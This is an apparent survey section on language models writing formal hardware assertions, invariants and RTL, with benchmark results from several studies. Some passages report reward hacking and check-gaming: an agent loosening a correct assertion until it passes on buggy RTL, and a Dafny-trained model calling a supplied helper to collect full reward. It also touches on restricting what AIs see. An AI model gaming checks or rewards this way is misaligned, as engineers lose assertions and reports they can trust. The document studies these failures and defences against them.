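Formal apps miss requirements that exist only in an English specification, such as the arbiter's rule about which requester has waited longer. Large language models can read the specification and write an assertion from it. Researchers also use these models to find invariants, write RTL and run formal tools. Many of the results below come from 2024 and 2025 models, and newer models would probably do better.

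### Compiling, holding and expressing the intent

An AI-written assertion has to compile, or the formal tool can't use it. It should also hold on a correct design, and it should express what the specification requires. Shih, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *FLAG*, give an example from a bus protocol, in which the data must remain stable while `VALID` is high and `READY` is low. SystemVerilog has an operator called `$stable`, so a model may write

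`(VALID && !READY) |-> $stable(DATA)`

This compiles, but `$stable` compares the data with the previous cycle. If the sender puts new data on the bus and raises `VALID` in the same cycle, the data has just changed, and the assertion fails on a correct design. The rule is really about the next cycle:

`(VALID && !READY) |-> ##1 $stable(DATA)`

An assertion can also hold without matching the specification. If the specification asks for an acknowledgement after exactly two cycles, a model might write `req |-> ##[1:3] ack`, which allows one to three. A formal tool will prove this assertion on a correct circuit and also on a faulty one that takes three cycles. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* that systems which select assertions mainly for passing the formal tool can favour weak or vacuous ones.

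### Assertions from documents

Models do best when a person has already picked out a single requirement and stated it in a sentence. *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 79 such tasks from FVEval, a public benchmark, using JasperGold to check whether each assertion was logically equivalent to an expert's. GPT-5's first attempt compiled in 75.9% of the tasks, and its average score for a single attempt was 71.8%, so most of its failures were probably failures to compile. With ten attempts, its score rose to 92.7%.

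Extracting the requirements from a whole document is harder. *Spec2Assertion* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to read specifications in segments and list the statements about signals. The model then replaced descriptions with signal names, kept only the statements with both a cause and an effect, and split these into triggers and consequences. A short program joined these into assertions.

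For four designs, this produced 479 assertions. Of these, 446 compiled, and JasperGold proved 118. All four designs were correct, so the 328 assertions that compiled but weren't proved don't indicate bugs. In each case, either the assertion was wrong, the tool lacked a constraint on the inputs, or the proof was too hard. Skipping the clean-up of the extracted statements for one design raised the number of assertions from 54 to 180, but the number proved rose only from 17 to 19.

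Wu and colleagues don't report how many of the 118 assertions express what the documents require. Their quality score measures how far apart an assertion's signals are in the RTL, because bugs that involve distant signals are harder to find. An assertion that misstates the relation between two distant signals would still score well.

FLAG gives the model less to write by generating thousands of candidate properties from templates. A solver discards those that contradict the timing diagrams in the protocol's documentation, and OpenAI's o1 model then selects the ones that the documentation's text supports. The researchers wrote a list of target properties and inspected every selection by hand.

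The selected properties covered 53 of the 58 targets across five of the six protocols, but only 6 of 27 on the sixth, the older PCI bus. One missed rule requires a signal to stay the same until a data phase completes, but the document defines the end of a data phase in a separate sentence, so a reader has to combine the two. The number of candidates also mattered, as the model found this rule among 20 candidates but missed it among 2,464.

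Few of the properties the model selected were wrong. One incorrect property, for the WISHBONE bus, allows an acknowledgement only during a request. The standard allows acknowledgements at any time, so a device that follows it could fail the check. The timing diagrams did not expose the mistake because they showed only some of the permitted cases.

### Assertions from the design itself

Reading the RTL helps a model use the right signal names and delays, but it can also lead the model to copy the design's bugs, as with the 4-bit adder described earlier. A repair loop can have the same effect even if the first assertion was right.

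*From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) presents ProofLoop, an agent that receives RTL and a description of what to verify. It searches the code, uses JasperGold to find which signals affect each other, and writes assertions. JasperGold then tries to prove them, and the agent revises those that fail, with up to three rounds of checking. On 192 designs from FVEval, with the open model Qwen3.5-35B, ProofLoop raised the rate of correct syntax from 78.3% to 93.7% and what the paper calls functional correctness from 43.2% to 82.0%.

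In ProofLoop, functional correctness means the share of assertions that JasperGold proved on the given RTL. Suppose the specification asks for an acknowledgement after two cycles, but the circuit takes three. The agent correctly writes `req |-> ##2 ack`, and JasperGold refutes it. If the agent then changes the 2 to a 3 to match the waveform, the proof succeeds and the score goes up, but the team loses the assertion that had found the bug. ProofLoop's test for vacuous proofs wouldn't catch this change, because the new proof isn't vacuous.

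Homs, Palomar and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI mess my RTL?*, openly accept this limitation. Their program, SVApshot, treats the current RTL as correct and has a model write assertions about it until the model produces only duplicates. The model gets up to five attempts to repair each assertion that fails. The proved assertions record the design's behaviour, so engineers can detect unwanted changes when an AI later edits the code. No person helps write the assertions. SVApshot took its rules for writing them from an earlier tool, AutoSVA2, but according to Zheng and colleagues that tool needed an engineer to audit and refine the results.

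Homs and colleagues judge the result mainly by coverage, the portion of the design's behaviour that the proved assertions explore. Coverage can be misleading because an assertion can involve most of a circuit's logic without being strict enough to detect an error in it. For a module that counts the 1s in a number, GPT-4.1 mini and the extension step produced 59 assertions. Only three passed, all after repair, yet they reached 93.9% coverage. Mali and Karfa list inflated coverage, vacuous proofs and redundancy among the main quality problems of AI-written assertions.

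Mutation testing is a stricter measure. Yan, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Coverage-Driven RTL Assertion Generation with Formal Exploration and Neuro-Symbolic Refinement*, use it to guide the model as well as to score it. Their system finds small changes to the RTL that the current assertions don't detect, and prompts GPT-5 for an assertion that would detect each one. If the proposed assertion fails the formal check, a second model call narrows down the form a correct assertion could take, and a solver searches for one. On seven designs, the system achieved about twice the mutation coverage of an earlier assertion miner.

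### Helper assertions for difficult proofs

Formal tools can check a proposed invariant completely, so a mistake by the model wastes time but can't produce a false proof. Su, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *CIll*, give an example of an invariant that is easy for a person to see and hard for an engine to find. This circuit adds three numbers in two different orders:

```
always_ff @(posedge clk)
  if (!rst_n) {r1, r2, r3, r4, d1, d2} <= 0;
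  else begin
    r1 <= a + b;    r2 <= c;
    r3 <= a + c;    r4 <= b;
    d1 <= r1 + r2;  d2 <= r3 + r4;
  end
```

The property to prove, `d1 == d2`, always holds, but plain induction fails because the property places no limit on `r1` to `r4`. In states the circuit can never enter, `r1 + r2` could differ from `r3 + r4`, and the outputs would then differ one cycle later. The helper assertion `r1 + r2 == r3 + r4` excludes those states. It holds after every step because both sides equal `a + b + c`. A standard IC3 engine describes states using individual bits, so the number of statements it needs to express this equality grows exponentially with the width of the numbers.

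CIll prompts ChatGPT-5.2 for such helpers, searches for a short counterexample to each one, and then tests whether the helpers and the original property are inductive together. If they aren't, CIll gives the model the state that broke the induction, and the model tries again. A run counts as a failure if the model edits the design or adds an assumption, which rules out some of the empty solutions described in the previous section.

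Su and colleagues tested CIll on three RISC-V processors with 222 checks. Conventional engines settled 146 of them, with a limit of five hours each:

| Processor | Checks | Left by conventional engines | Then proved with CIll |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NERV | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| PicoRV32 | 85 | 38 | 38 |
| SERV | 42 | 33 | 0 |

One of the PicoRV32 proofs exceeded the time limit. The checks replaced multiplication and division with simpler operations, and CIll could not complete the proofs with real multiplication and division. SERV processes data one bit at a time, so the shortest counterexample to a bad helper can be nearly 100 cycles long, and the first filter often misses it.

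A second study, *Large Lemma Miners* (Peled, Kroening and colleagues, 2025), compared models with commercial tools. It gave GPT-5 and five Claude models 109 proof tasks. With feedback from the checker, at least one model solved each of 98 tasks. These were all 49 tasks that came mostly from short C programs or had appeared as examples in the prompt, and 49 of the other 60. The best model, Claude 4.7 Opus, solved 94.

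Peled and colleagues then selected 31 tasks that at least one of three formal tools had failed to prove within ten minutes, and allowed an hour for each:

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| Language models with a checker, best result of all runs | 27 |
| JasperGold | 25 |
| VC Formal | 13 |
| rIC3 | 13 |
| At least one of the three formal tools | 30 |

The models did better than any single tool, but a team with all three tools would have needed the models for only one task, which they solved in 29 seconds. CIll's results are stronger evidence that models can extend what formal engines prove, although Su and colleagues did not include the commercial tools in their comparison.

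### Writing and improving RTL

Models can also use assertions to clarify a vague specification before they write the RTL. *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (Tan, Meng and Lyu, 2026) describes a system in which a model first writes assertions from the specification. It then translates them into English and adds them to the specification, for example to define what a divider should do when the divisor is 0. The model then writes the RTL, and a formal tool checks it against the assertions. If a check fails, the model decides whether the RTL, the specification or the assertion was wrong and revises that one.

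The final judgement comes from outside this loop. The researchers ran each benchmark's own tests and, for the floating-point unit and the OR1200 processor, also an equivalence check against a reference design. The table shows how often one attempt by GPT-5.4 was correct:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Original request | With added requirements | With one repair round as well |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Floating-point unit | 9 | 12.2% | 22.2% | 43.3% |
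| OR1200 processor | 38 | 31.6% | 45.9% | 62.6% |
| CVDP, mixed design tasks | 76 | 56.9% | 72.8% | 75.8% |

The added requirements can also cause errors. For one divider, the model wrote a requirement about matching the widths of two numbers. When it wrote the RTL, it followed this too literally and cut off part of the remainder. A counterexample exposed the error, and the model clarified the requirement.

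Other systems improve circuits that already work. In 2025, Google's AlphaEvolve changed the Verilog of a Google chip. *EvolVE* (2026) reports a model-driven search that redesigned a circuit for matrix multiplication. Among other changes, the search reduced a buffer from 2*n* − 1 rows to *n*. Total time fell from 1,448 to 1,280 nanoseconds, and area fell by about 7%. The new version needs fewer clock cycles, so an equivalence checker that compares outputs cycle by cycle would reject it.

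### Formal results as training reward

Most training for assertion writing rewards a model for reproducing the text of a reference assertion. This penalises a correct assertion that is worded differently, and barely penalises a wrong delay. Zou and colleagues instead compare meanings, using a checker that tries to prove the model's assertion from the reference, and then the reference from the model's assertion. *Automated SVA Generation with LLMs* (2026) uses the same two-way test to score models.

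If the reference is `req |-> ##2 ack`, the verdicts and weights look like this:

| Model's assertion | Relation to the reference | Weight |
|---|---|---:|
| `req \|-> ##2 ack` | Equivalent | 1.0 |
| `req \|-> ##[1:3] ack` | Weaker | 0.6 |
| `1 \|-> ##2 ack` | Stronger: `ack` must be high even without a request | 0.4 |
| `req \|-> ##3 ack` | Neither implies the other | 0 |

The weights determine how much a small model learns from each of its own attempts. For every attempt with a weight above 0, a larger teacher model that is given the reference shows which words it would have been more likely to produce. The small model has 7 billion parameters, half as many as the teacher. On a second FVEval set, it beat the teacher by 7.5 percentage points on assertions with limited delays and by 11.4 on those that require something to happen eventually. The checker can't evaluate "eventually", so the second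 gain did not come from direct formal feedback on such assertions.

Although the reward is formal, this method still needs a person or program to write a reference assertion for every training example beforehand.

*ChipSeek* (2025) trains a model to write RTL and uses simulation to decide whether a design works. A design that passes all the tests earns further reward for lower power, delay and area than a reference circuit. A design with a fault that the tests miss can still earn the full reward.

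A formal check covers every input, but a model can still exploit an incomplete specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports such cases in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The researchers trained a model to write programs that satisfy a formal contract. Some tasks included a helper function that already returned the answer, so the model called it and received full reward without writing the algorithm. The model's answers also became short and repetitive, and some earned only the partial reward for code that builds. In the cases with full reward, the verifier worked correctly, but the contracts did not require the intended program.

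*SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications for software, blocks some of these shortcuts. A candidate gets no reward if it contains an assumption, changes the original program, or is trivial, such as a specification that only requires "true". Without the rule against trivial specifications, an empty specification that passes could earn more than a serious attempt that fails, and the model might learn to write empty ones. The rule catches obvious cases, but a nontrivial specification can still omit the requirement that matters.

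### Agents that run the tools

ProofLoop and CIll choose their own next steps, running a formal engine and reading its waveforms as needed. Among chip-tool vendors, Siemens launched a similar product, the Questa One Agentic Toolkit, in February 2026, and Cadence and Synopsys have their own.

ProofLoop's results suggest that such agents are better at fixing syntax errors than at repairing refuted assertions. The agent corrected 59.3% of its syntax failures after reading the error messages, but fully repaired only 20 of the 101 cases in which JasperGold refuted an assertion. Removing the agent's access to JasperGold's analysis of the circuit reduced the share of proved assertions more than removing the repair loop did. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving the model better information before it wrote anything.

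Several research agents still involve engineers. Zheng and colleagues report that Saarthi plans the verification, writes assertions and tries to close coverage gaps, but asks a person to step in when its agents can't resolve a problem. SuperSAGA starts from a verification plan that people have reviewed.

### General models and restricted AIs

The models in these studies learned from human text, or started from models that did. They may replace the expert who writes assertions, but they are not restricted AIs. FLAG, for example, relies on o1's general knowledge of protocols to infer rules that the documents don't state.

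The models that work on proofs also use more than the circuit's logic. CIll gives ChatGPT the original SystemVerilog and leaves out processors whose code another program generated. Peled and colleagues' method can't use designs that exist only as gates. Reducing a circuit to gates to hide traces of people, as suggested in the previous section, would therefore remove information these methods use. Names may matter less than structure, because Peled and colleagues' models had no difficulty when the researchers swapped variable names in small state machines.

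A company could have a general model write the properties and give them to a restricted AI as tasks. The restricted AI would then see only circuits and formal statements. But the general model's properties would define success, so if they misstated or omitted a requirement, that error would carry over into the restricted AI's work.

### Who checks the AI's specification

The studies use several substitutes for an engineer who reads the specification. Mashnoor and colleagues assume the RTL is correct, Zou and colleagues compare each assertion with a reference, and Tan and colleagues judge the finished circuit instead of the assertions. These methods work in an experiment because a correct design or answer already exists, but a team building a new chip has neither.

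Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, AssertLLM2, supplies correct and faulty versions of 83 designs. A useful assertion should hold on the correct version and fail on the faulty one. The benchmark measures how well a model writes assertions in general, but a team can't use it to check whether a particular assertion for its new chip is right.

People can review the assertions directly, as Shih and colleagues did, but this soon becomes difficult as the number grows. Yan and colleagues' system produced 477 assertions for PicoRV32 alone. Translating assertions back into English would let engineers review them without learning the property language. Another system in Zheng and colleagues' survey translates them automatically and compares the translation with the original sentence. A match shows that little meaning was lost in translation, but not that the sentence was the right requirement or that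 the list of assertions is complete.

Shih and colleagues suggest that engineers who know how a protocol works, but not how to write assertions, could draw their own timing diagrams. FLAG would discard every candidate that contradicts a diagram. This would let engineers state their intent through examples, but each example covers only the case it shows. To remove the wrong WISHBONE property, an engineer would have to think of drawing an acknowledgement that arrives without a request.
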